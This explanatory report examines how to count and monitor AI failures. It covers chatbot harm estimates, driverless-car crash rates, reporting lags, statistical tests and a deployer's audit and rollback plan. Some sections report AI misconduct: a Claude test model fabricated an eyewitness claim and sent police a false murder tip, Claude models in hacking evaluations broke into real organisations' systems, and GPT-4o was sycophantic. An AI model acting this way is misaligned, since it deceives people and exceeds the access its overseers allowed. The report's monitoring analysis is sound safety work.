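The AI Incident Database had 2 matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six were about individual people, three described safety tests and three were articles about a wider pattern. The OECD's monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and general articles left only one incident for 2024 and three for 2025. Neither source can be used to count the harmful conversations that took place, because few of them make the news.

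They therefore built an estimate from other figures. They scaled up ChatGPT's published user numbers to include other companies' chatbots and assumed that 18% of the total were American. This gave 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied these numbers by 0.15%, which OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives as the share of ChatGPT's weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

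| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The totals for 2025 look inconsistent at first. The monthly failure shares average 40%, and 40% of 12 million is 4.8 million rather than 4 million. However, use grew quickly, so the later and safer months count for more. If users increased steadily between the published figures, about 44% of the year's conversations took place by the end of July, 20% in August and September, and 36% after that. The weighted share is then

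0.44 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.36 × 8% ≈ 33%

and 33% of 12 million is 4 million. The arithmetic is sound, apart from a misprint that turns the final division upside down.

The inputs are much weaker. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying conversations by a failure share, so dividing harm by conversations gives the same failure share. Their finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore restates what they took from OpenAI about its own models. The incident databases contributed almost nothing to it.

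OpenAI also warns that it chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The true number of harmful responses in 2025 could be far below 4 million. The downward trend could still be right if the tests overstated every model's failures equally.

The last two failure shares are close to OpenAI's published results. In its automated tests of self-harm conversations, 23% of responses from the August version of GPT-5 failed, compared with 9% from the October version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two narrower self-harm tests, in which failure rates fell from 13% to 7% and from 20% to 11%.

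The 60% for earlier models is harder to confirm because OpenAI's text gives only a relative comparison for GPT-4o. Clinicians judged that the October model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. If the October model's failure share was 8%, GPT-4o's would have been about 17%. If 17% replaces 60%, harmful responses per conversation fall only from 17% to 14%, and their total rises about two and a half times. The clinicians rated a different set of conversations, so 17% isn't necessarily the better figure, but most of the apparent improvement depends on which of the two is used.

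Applying OpenAI's figures to other companies is another large assumption. By the end of 2025, about 40% of the users in the estimate were on other chatbots, and Google, the second largest provider, had published no comparable data by May 2026. If the other chatbots had not improved after July 2025, the overall failure share for the year would have been about 44%, which is a fall of roughly a quarter rather than nearly half. Mengesha and colleagues single out companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. Most of the well-known suicides linked to chatbots involved teenagers, so an average across all users could fall while the risk to teenagers rose.

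Mengesha and colleagues assign a probability of 59% to "mitigating", 10% to "escalating" and 32% to no clear classification. That caution seems right. The sixfold increase in database entries is not good evidence that chatbots became more dangerous, because use grew about threefold and newspapers took more interest in the subject. It is also uncertain whether chatbots became much safer. Comparing whole years would also miss a problem that began and ended within a single year, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did in April 2025.

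### Driverless cars under changing rules

Mengesha and colleagues also applied the method to self-driving cars in the United States, where crash reports are mandatory for these cars. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the distance driven rose from an estimated 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability of "mitigating" at 91%.

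The road safety agency NHTSA requires makers and operators of automated cars to report crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. An amendment to the order took effect on 16 June 2025, halfway through the second year. According to ASA, a trade association for car repairers, companies mostly no longer have to report driverless-car crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. The amendment also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash by different companies. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports criticised the amendment for dropping some reports and for doing little about companies that underreport.

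If the crash rate had stayed at 9.4, there would have been about 1,760 crashes in 2025, and the new rules would have had to remove about 740 reports in six and a half months. That seems unlikely, but the mileage is also uncertain because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up from distances that Waymo had announced, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of all driverless miles, 49% and 68%. The 68% was actually Waymo's share of crash reports, which equals its share of miles only if its cars crash as often per mile as other companies' cars.

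With 68% alone, the 2025 distance falls to about 137 million miles and the crash rate to 7.5 per million. Only about 270 missing reports would then be enough to hide a constant rate. "Mitigating" is still the most likely answer, but 91% looks too high. A safer comparison would count only crashes that both versions of the rules covered, such as those where an airbag deployed.

Differences in technology can distort comparisons between companies as well. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that learns of them only when owners contact it. This problem mainly affects driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars. A manufacturer that improved its data links could report more crashes even if its cars had become safer.

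### An index of incidents per use

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. They argue that insurers should do more to cover AI agents, and the lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

One comparison uses an incident index and a usage index, each combining several series and set to 1 in 2023. The incident index includes entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as content they reported to NCMEC. The usage index includes the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on model access. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%.

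The ratio still fell, by between 69% and 89%, when Trout and colleagues removed any single series. When they removed two at a time, it fell in 35 of 36 combinations. In the exception, the incident index contained only the two companies' own disclosures, which had little data for 2023.

These checks can't detect a bias that most of the series share. Entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled while usage rose 19 times. If the true failure rate stayed constant, a failure's chance of reaching the database must have fallen by a factor of about ten. A drop that large is quite plausible here, though it would be hard to believe for crashes or insurance claims. When people use chatbots 19 times as much, newspapers won't print 19 times as many stories about chatbot errors, and volunteers couldn't enter them all if they did. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs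 the effect of greater public attention.

The companies' figures may be biased in the other direction, because a company that invests in detection finds more violations. Only one comparison takes both the numerator and the denominator from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages grew by a factor of 5.8, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. This comparison covers a single year and mostly concerns misuse by customers, so it can't replace the 80% figure, but the improvement was much smaller with a better-matched denominator.

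Spending and user numbers are also poor measures of exposure. A business that pays twice as much for a better model may use it for the same number of tasks. The index is therefore reasonable evidence that publicly recorded incidents have grown more slowly than the industry, but weak evidence that AI has become more reliable.

### Comparing the mix of reports

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a medicine, so they can't calculate the rate of a side effect from reports. They use disproportionality analysis instead, which asks whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. The same method works for AI products. Suppose a regulator has 10,000 reports about AI assistants:

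| | Wrong medicine dose | Any other failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| All other assistants | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |

Wrong doses make up 6% of the reports about Assistant A and 2% of the reports about the other assistants. The proportional reporting ratio is 6% divided by 2%, or 3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.3 to 4.0. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and the regulator has a reason to investigate how Assistant A handles doses.

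The comparison doesn't require the number of uses. If Assistant A had twice as many users, or users who were twice as likely to complain about everything, both of its cells would double and the 6% would stay the same. The comparison also works if people report wrong doses more readily than other failures, as long as the difference is about the same for every assistant.

However, the ratio describes only the mix of failures. If Assistant A failed ten times as often as its competitors for every type of failure, its ratio would be 1. The ratio can also rise when the product improves. If Assistant A's developer halved all the other failures and left the dose errors alone, wrong doses would make up 60 of 530 reports, or 11%, and the ratio would rise from 3 to 5.7.

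Publicity can also create a false signal. After a newspaper story about Assistant A's dose errors, its users may report them more often, while users of other assistants do not. The regulator can check for this by recalculating the ratio using only reports from before the story. If the ratio was already near 3, the story didn't cause it.

### Groups over-represented among reports

A system may also fail some groups more often than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this that compares a group's share of reports with its share of the people exposed to the system. If women over 65 make up 20% of a chatbot's users and file 35% of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. The evaluator needs to know who uses the system, but not how many times it was used or how many failures went unreported.

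Over-representation can mean that a group suffers more failures or that it reports more. To separate the two, let F be a failure, R a report and G membership of the group. The group's relative risk is

RR = P(F | G) / P(F)

Let k be the number of reports per failure across the whole population, P(R) / P(F), and let k_G be the same ratio within the group. By Bayes' rule, the group's over-representation is

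P(G | R) / P(G) = P(R | G) / P(R)

Substituting P(R | G) = k_G · P(F | G) and P(R) = k · P(F) gives

over-representation = (k_G / k) · RR

Suppose the evaluator is willing to assume that the group files at most b times as many reports per failure as the population does, so that k_G / k is no more than b. If the over-representation is at least β, then

RR ≥ β / b

In the example β is 1.75. If the group files at most 25% more reports per failure than average, b is 1.25, and its risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If it might file up to 75% more, the lower bound is 1 and the reports provide no evidence of extra risk. The reports alone can't show which value of b is right. If the group files fewer reports per failure than average, its true risk is higher than its share of reports suggests.

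### Checking repeatedly

Reports arrive continuously, so an evaluator will want to test them every week or even after every report. But an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate only if the evaluator runs it once. An evaluator who repeats the test as the data accumulate, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm within ten tests and about 37% within a hundred. With unlimited testing a false alarm is certain, because a random run of reports from one group will eventually produce a significant result.

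A sequential test requires stronger evidence before raising an alarm, so that the chance of a false alarm across all looks at the data stays below a chosen limit. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2022) explains MaxSPRT, a sequential test that drug regulators often use. At each look, the analyst calculates how much better the data fit a raised risk than no raised risk, and compares the result with a threshold fixed before monitoring began.

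Dai and colleagues tried several tests, and the one they recommend works like a series of bets. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users, and the evaluator wants to know whether it files more than 35% of reports, which is 1.75 times its share of users. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of £1 and bets half of it on each report. A report from the group multiplies the stake by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.35) = 1.325, and any other report multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.825.

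If the group files exactly 35% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.35 × 1.325 + 0.65 × 0.825 = 1, so the bet is fair. The stake may grow by luck, but the chance that it ever reaches £290 is at most 1 in 290, however often the evaluator looks. If an evaluator tests 29 groups at once and raises an alarm when any stake reaches £290, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 10%. If the group files half of all reports, the stake grows by about 4.5% per report and reaches £290 after roughly 130 reports. The real test also adjusts the size of the bets as it goes.

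### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues ran their tests on the VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set the threshold at 2. They reasoned that people without the condition were unlikely to report it at more than twice the average reporting rate, so a group over-represented more than twofold must include real cases.

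The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and males aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. A faster but less strictly valid test flagged the 18 to 29 group on 22 February, after 34 reports. Later medical studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. These dates show what might have been possible, but the researchers chose myocarditis with hindsight. They also estimated the number of vaccinated people in each group by assuming that age and sex were unrelated, and the test didn't account for any difference between groups in how common myocarditis is without a vaccine.

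For a harder test, the researchers used real mortgage applications to three large American lenders in 2019. They counted a refusal as a failure if the applicant had healthy finances, measured by debt relative to income. No reporting scheme existed, so they simulated one, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Neither the mortgage applications nor the vaccine reports are records of AI failures.

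When the threshold was 1.2 and financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638 reports. The groups it flagged had an average risk 1.70 times that of the population. When the researchers reversed the pattern, so that applicants in the worst financial position complained most, the alarm came after 403 reports and the average risk was 1.65 times the population's. Higher thresholds required far more reports, with an average of over 16,000 at 1.8 when healthy applicants complained most.

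The less strict test did worse when reporting was badly skewed. At a threshold of 1.6, with the least healthy applicants complaining most, the groups it flagged first had an average risk only 5% above normal. In that simulation at least one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per failure as the population did (b = 2.7), so an over-representation of 1.6 for such a group is no evidence of extra risk.

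A sequential test controls only false alarms that come from chance. If a group is simply more likely to report failures, additional data will make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. Schuemie and colleagues studied a similar problem in American health records on the 2009–2010 swine flu vaccine. They collected 93 conditions that the vaccine almost certainly does not cause, such as a bruised toe, and checked how often their methods still linked these conditions to the vaccine. One method, which compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year, had a large bias. Correcting for such bias changed the results more than correcting for testing the data repeatedly.

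An AI deployer could do the same with complaints about problems its software can't have caused. Suppose women over 65 make up 20% of a shop's customers but file 25% of its complaints about late deliveries, and their parcels are late no more often than anyone else's. They report 1.25 times as readily as the average customer. The evaluator can use that figure for b instead of guessing, provided these women are no readier to complain about the chatbot than about deliveries.

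## How long do failures take to come to light?

The detection lag is the time from a failure to its appearance in the record that an evaluator counts. It can be a few minutes when a user tells a chatbot that its code doesn't run, or several years when a patient sues over a tumour that software missed. Anyone who counts this month's failures from this month's reports will therefore count too few. The undercount is largest for the newest version of a system, because its failures have had the least time to appear in the record.

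### Five stages of delay

The delay has up to five stages. An output takes time to cause harm, somebody takes time to notice the harm, and that person may wait before reporting it. Then somebody has to confirm that the AI system was at fault, and the result has to be published. A failure can enter a company's complaint log after the third stage, but it usually reaches a public database only after all five.

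In the Birmingham case, the chief constable had to explain the invented football match 38 days after the police report. The force took another 42 days to name Copilot as the source, and the OECD's entry came 51 days after that. Outsiders could check whether the match had taken place, but they needed someone inside the force to tell them where the claim came from.

Averages for these stages are hard to find. Legal time limits and individual cases at least give an idea of the range:

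| Signal | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage appeal | Up to 65 days to appeal, then usually up to 30 for the insurer to decide | Legal limits |
| Complaint about content moderation in the EU | Users have at least six months to complain | Legal minimum |
| Court sanction | 14 days from the filing until the opponent questioned the citations, 113 until the judge's order | *Mata v. Avianca* |
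| Compensation | About 15 months from the chatbot's answer to the ruling | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* |

Deadlines for incident reports limit only the time between discovery and report. California's 15 days, for example, start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that discovers a failure a year after it happened can still report it on time.

For court sanctions, a typical delay can't be calculated from Charlotin's list, because it gives only the date of each decision. The decisions also come at different points in a dispute. The entry for *Flowz Digital v. Caroline Dalal* records an order requiring lawyers to explain themselves, while the entry for Thomas Neusom, a Florida lawyer, records a one-year suspension that followed a grievance committee's report. Even with filing dates added, an average would mix quick warnings with the end of long disciplinary proceedings.

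### Three faults in Claude in August 2025

Anthropic has published unusually precise dates for one set of failures. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models:

| Fault | Effect | Began | Main fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
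| Wrong settings on some servers | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| A compiler error | The model sometimes skipped the likeliest next word | 25 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 10 and 18 |

The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), dates the compiler error one day later, from 26 August to 5 September.

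By late August, developers were sharing examples of poor code and contradictory answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some suspected that Anthropic was limiting quality to save computing power or had quietly swapped the models. The answers had got worse, but Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand and that the faults alone caused the decline.

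The first fault went unrecognised for weeks, probably because it was small. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, and Anthropic corrected the routing six days later. The fault was therefore still small for 24 of the 30 days. The increase in misrouted traffic can't explain all the complaints, though, because the other two faults had begun four days before the routing change.

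McAllister gives several reasons for the delay. Anthropic's tests weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change to the servers.

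Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck instead by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check a single piece of software. A unit test might have caught the compiler error before any user did, but it would have been less likely to catch the routing fault, which depended on how live traffic moved between servers.

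### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Users could see that Claude's answers had got worse, but no user was in a position to notice when a Claude model sent police a false murder tip in July 2026. Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site contained no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions had forbidden the model to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out submitting forms.

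The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October and the public on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

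Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, because it had ended up in spam and never reached investigators. This kept the harm small, but it also meant that the only outsiders who might have complained never saw the tip. Even a detective who read it would probably have blamed a mistaken or dishonest witness rather than an AI company's test.

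The police heard about the tip after 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to notice it and another nine to tell them. A reporting deadline would have done little to shorten the first delay. California's law doesn't cover an incident this minor, but nine days would have been well within its 15-day limit.

### Failures found by searching old logs

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had found in its logs much more serious failures that no outsider had reported. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs of hacking tests, which the company began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three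 organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic discovered it about seven months later, in August, when staff gathering transcripts for METR came across a set that the first search had overlooked. The company then ran an initial scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. Anthropic reported in September that this search had found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

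Finding the four incidents again is encouraging but doesn't prove that the wider search would catch nearly every incident. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about one time in 16. The reviewers also knew beforehand what those four looked like.

The lag in these cases depends mostly on when Anthropic decided to look. If OpenAI had disclosed its breach two months later, Anthropic might well have found the April incident two months later too. A search also requires that the logs still exist. A company that deleted its test transcripts after six months would have lost the January run before August, which is one reason to specify what data developers must preserve, as GovAI recommends.

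### Why recent failures look rare

An evaluator can correct for late reports if the usual delays are known. Suppose that by the end of November a shop has received 40 valid complaints about answers its chatbot gave that month. In the past, about 25% of the complaints about a month's answers had arrived by the end of that month. The shop should therefore expect about

40 / 0.25 = 160

complaints about November's answers in the end, with 120 still to come. Statisticians call the shop's data right-truncated, because a failure appears only if its delay is shorter than the time that has passed since it happened.

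Without this correction, a chatbot that hasn't changed will always appear to be improving:

| Month of the answers | Complaints by the end of November | Share normally in by then | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 160 | 100% | 160 |
| September | 136 | 85% | 160 |
| October | 96 | 60% | 160 |
| November | 40 | 25% | 160 |

A chart of the complaints received so far would show a fall of three-quarters since August, even though the expected total is the same for every month.

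The estimate for November is rough. With only 40 complaints, chance alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 114 to 218 for the expected total. If the share that arrives in the first month could be anywhere between 20% and 30%, the range widens to about 95 to 270. Waiting another month makes the estimate more precise. If 96 complaints about November have arrived by the end of December, when 60% should have arrived, the range from chance alone narrows to about 130 to 195.

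The 160 is a forecast of complaints, so it leaves out the failures that nobody will ever report, however long the shop waits.

### Estimating the delays without the same bias

An evaluator has to estimate the 25% from past complaints, and can easily get it wrong because those records are truncated too. Suppose that of the 160 complaints about each month, 40 arrive in the same month, 56 in the next, 40 in the third and 24 in the fourth.

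By the end of November, the shop has received 432 complaints about the four months in the table, of which 160 (37%) arrived in the same month as the answer. That share is higher than normal because the 432 include all the quick complaints about November but none of the slow ones. If the shop used it to forecast the total for November, it would get 108 complaints, which is too low.

Insurers have the same problem with claims that customers haven't filed yet. One of their standard solutions, the chain-ladder method, measures how much each month's total grows as it gets older, using only months that are old enough to show that growth:

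- August, September and October together had 120 complaints after one month and 288 after two, so their total grew by a factor of 2.4.
- August and September had 192 after two months and 272 after three, a factor of about 1.417.
- August had 136 after three months and 160 after four, a factor of about 1.176.

Multiplying November's 40 complaints by all three factors gives the right answer:

40 × 2.4 × 1.417 × 1.176 ≈ 160

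The last factor depends on a single month, so in practice the shop would want a longer history. The method also can't account for delays longer than any in the data. If some customers complain only after six months, perhaps when they do their accounts, four months of records will give too low a total.

### When the delays change

All these calculations assume that people report as quickly as they used to, but publicity can change that. Suppose a news story about the chatbot makes customers complain sooner, so half of November's 160 complaints arrive by the end of the month. The shop receives 80, divides by the old 25% and forecasts 320, twice the true number.

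The shop can't tell at that point whether customers are complaining sooner or failures have doubled, but December's complaints should help. If failures had doubled and the delays had stayed the same, about 112 more complaints about November would arrive in December. If customers were only complaining sooner, at most 80 more would ever arrive.

A story may also prompt people to report failures from months ago that they hadn't bothered to mention. These late complaints make the usual delays look longer than they are. If the shop includes them when it calculates the growth factors, its forecasts for later months will be too high.

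A new model can also change the delays, because some failures are easier to notice than others. A Chinese character in an English answer is obvious immediately, but a customer may not notice a wrong tax figure for months. Suppose the shop's new model makes fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones, so only 10% of complaints arrive in the first month. Forty complaints in that month would then imply an eventual total of 400, and a forecast of 160 would be far too low.

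Recalculating the pattern of delays after each model change helps only partly, because nobody can observe a four-month delay in a model that has been in use for four weeks. A random audit of the new model's answers doesn't have to wait for complaints, although its reviewers could also miss subtle mistakes.

### Models replaced before the reports arrive

If a developer replaces its models quickly, many complaints about each one will arrive after it is no longer in use. With the delays in the shop example, a model that was in use for two months would eventually draw 320 complaints, but only 136 (42.5%) would have arrived by the day it was replaced. For a model in use for one month, the share would be 25%.

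This delay makes new models look better than the ones they replace. If the shop compared a new model's 40 complaints after one month with the 160 it eventually received about one month of the old model's answers, it would see a 75% improvement where there was none. A fairer comparison would use the old model's count after one month. The shop also has to record which model produced each answer, or it will blame the new model for late complaints about the old one.

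Anthropic had difficulty separating the effects of different changes in spring 2026, when users complained that Claude Code, its programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and it reversed that change 34 days later. A change on 26 March contained a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning, which the company fixed after 15 days. On 16 April the company told the model to write shorter answers, and it withdrew that instruction four days later.

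The company had begun investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's use of the tool initially reproduced the problems. The lags were about as long as those of 2025, despite the better tests Anthropic had promised. The comparison isn't quite a fair test of those promises, because the 2026 problems came from changes to the product rather than to the servers. The first change was also a deliberate trade-off between speed and quality, which the company had announced to users.

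Anthropic introduced the instruction to write shorter answers on the same day that it released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. A user who noticed worse code that week could have blamed the model, the instruction or both. Anthropic separated their effects by removing parts of the instructions and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic explained the problems publicly on 23 April, a week after releasing Opus 4.7, even though two of the three changes had affected only older models.

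The hacking incident from January 2026 took even longer to surface. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and Opus 4.7 in April but didn't find the incident until August, so it could not consider the incident when deciding whether to release either model.

Late evidence can still be useful if the developer checks whether newer models behave the same way. After the incidents came to light, Anthropic built a simulated hacking test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind one of the real incidents, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems, but the results suggest that the problem is less common in the newer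 models and still present.

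## What should AI developers and deployers monitor?

A deployer should record what happens after people use its AI system's outputs, and have experts check a small random sample of those outputs every month. A developer should combine deployers' reports with its own logs, count failures separately for each model version, and search old logs for any newly confirmed kind of failure. Some of this is established practice. Companies counted complaints, refunds and repeat contacts long before chatbots existed, and American government auditors have used random samples to check insurance denials and hospital records. Collecting reports from people who never used the system is still mostly a proposal. The plan below is an inference from the evidence on each signal, and its thresholds are illustrative, not an industry standard.

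### Signals for a deployer

Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant that helps 100,000 customers a month. The shop counts a conversation as a failure if the assistant says something false about an order, price or policy, or does something the customer didn't ask for. For each signal, the shop then writes down what counts, which measure of exposure to divide by, and how long to wait before judging a month's figure.

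| Signal | What counts | Divide by | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid complaints | Staff confirm that the assistant failed | Customers helped in the month of the answer | Four months, or a correction for late complaints |
| Reversals | Staff overturn the assistant's decision, such as a refused return | Decisions made, with the number challenged shown separately | Until the deadline for challenges has passed |
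| Refunds | Staff record a wrong answer as the reason for paying | Customers helped | Four months |
| Repeat contacts | The customer gets in touch about the same order within seven days | Customers helped | Seven days |
| Staff corrections | An employee withdraws or rewrites what the assistant wrote | Answers that employees looked at | One day |
| Random audit | Reviewers find a failure | Conversations reviewed | Two weeks |

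The count of repeat contacts should include phone calls and emails. Otherwise the assistant would appear to improve whenever unhappy customers gave up on the chat and rang instead. The shop should also record how many employees made corrections, because a few people can produce most of them. In the American hospital study, one doctor wrote nearly a third of the comments on the AI scribe.

Suppose reviewers audit 500 randomly chosen conversations a month. At five minutes each, this takes about 42 hours, or roughly one employee's working week. If they find 10 failures, the estimated failure rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.6%. If the system handles about 100,000 conversations a month, a 2% rate means about 2,000 failures. If staff eventually confirm 100 complaints about that month, about 5% of the failures led to a valid complaint.

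The shop could set its alarm at 20 failures in a month's sample. If the true failure rate stays at 2%, the chance of a false alarm within a year is about 4%. If the rate triples to 6%, the audit has a 98% chance of raising the alarm in the first month. If it only doubles to 4%, the chance is about 53% in the first month and 78% within two. But if the normal rate were actually 2.5% rather than 2%, the chance of a false alarm within a year would be about 30%, so the shop should run several months of audits to estimate the normal rate before it sets the threshold.

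### Testing a new version

A monthly audit is a slow way to judge a new model or new instructions, so the shop first tries each change on some of its customers. For two weeks, 5,000 randomly chosen customers get the new version while 45,000 keep the old one. If one customer in a thousand eventually makes a valid complaint, the new version will draw about five, most of them after the trial has ended.

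Repeat contacts are more useful here because they are common and arrive within a week. Suppose 10% of customers with the old version get in touch again, compared with 11.5% of those with the new one. The difference of 1.5 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Many of these customers have a new question, but random assignment should make new questions about equally common in both groups. The new version might still prompt more harmless follow-ups, for instance by inviting further questions, so somebody has to read the conversations before concluding that it is worse.

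### Who acts, and when to roll back

Each alarm needs a named person who has the authority to act on it:

| Trigger | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmed leak of another customer's data, dangerous advice or unauthorised payment | Duty manager, within 30 minutes | The manager switches off the assistant for that task, and staff take over |
| At least 20 failures in the monthly audit | Head of customer service, within a day | A second reviewer rechecks the flagged conversations. If at least 20 are still failures, the shop reverses the change that caused them, or limits the assistant to simpler tasks if nobody can find the cause |
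| Clearly more repeat contacts with a new version | Product manager, within two days | The trial stops growing while reviewers compare 300 conversations from each version, without knowing which is which. The old version returns unless they find a harmless explanation |
| A sequential test detects a rise in valid complaints | Support manager, within a week | Reviewers audit extra conversations on the subject of the complaints |

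A single serious failure is enough reason for the duty manager to act, because more customers could suffer the same harm while the manager waited for statistical evidence. Less serious errors, such as wrong delivery dates, can wait for the audit.

Many organisations don't know whether they could meet the 30-minute limit. ISACA (2026), a professional association for fields such as IT audit and security, asked European professionals how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident. 21% said within half an hour, while 59% didn't know. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, reports that 71% of organisations had never practised responding to an AI incident. The shop should rehearse a shutdown and check that its staff could handle the extra work. It also needs a substitute in case the developer has retired the old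 model.

Staff should save a copy of the faulty version before changing anything. EU law has a similar requirement for high-risk systems, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. After a serious incident, a developer must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Saving the evidence first is sensible even for a shop's assistant, which will rarely count as high-risk.

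A rollback doesn't help customers who have already relied on a wrong answer, so the shop also has to search its logs to find them. In the Air Canada case, such a search might have found other passengers who had received the same wrong advice.

### Linking a complaint to an output

A customer who complains in November about an answer from August may remember only that "the chat" promised a refund. To find the cause, the shop needs a record that links the complaint to the output. For each answer, it should contain:

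- a request identifier, which the customer can see and quote
- the time and the model version
- the shop's instructions to the model, and any documents or tools the model used
- the exact output
- any changes that staff made before using it
- the order, refund or decision that the output affected

A record of a failure should include the model's answer as well as the question, because asking the question again later may not reproduce the failure. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and the developer may have withdrawn the version that failed.

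Two incidents at Anthropic show why details beyond the model's name and version matter. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a new model and an instruction to write shorter answers on the same day, so nobody could have separated their effects using the model version alone. In August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. A deployer could not have seen this from the model's name, but the developer could use a request identifier to look up which server had produced a bad answer.

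Human edits to AI output can reveal errors that nobody reports. Dai and colleagues list the AI scribe's draft and its edit history among the information that a hospital could attach to a doctor's report. If a doctor changes a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg, the hospital can find the error without waiting for the doctor to report it. But many edits only concern style, and a note may be unedited because nobody read it carefully.

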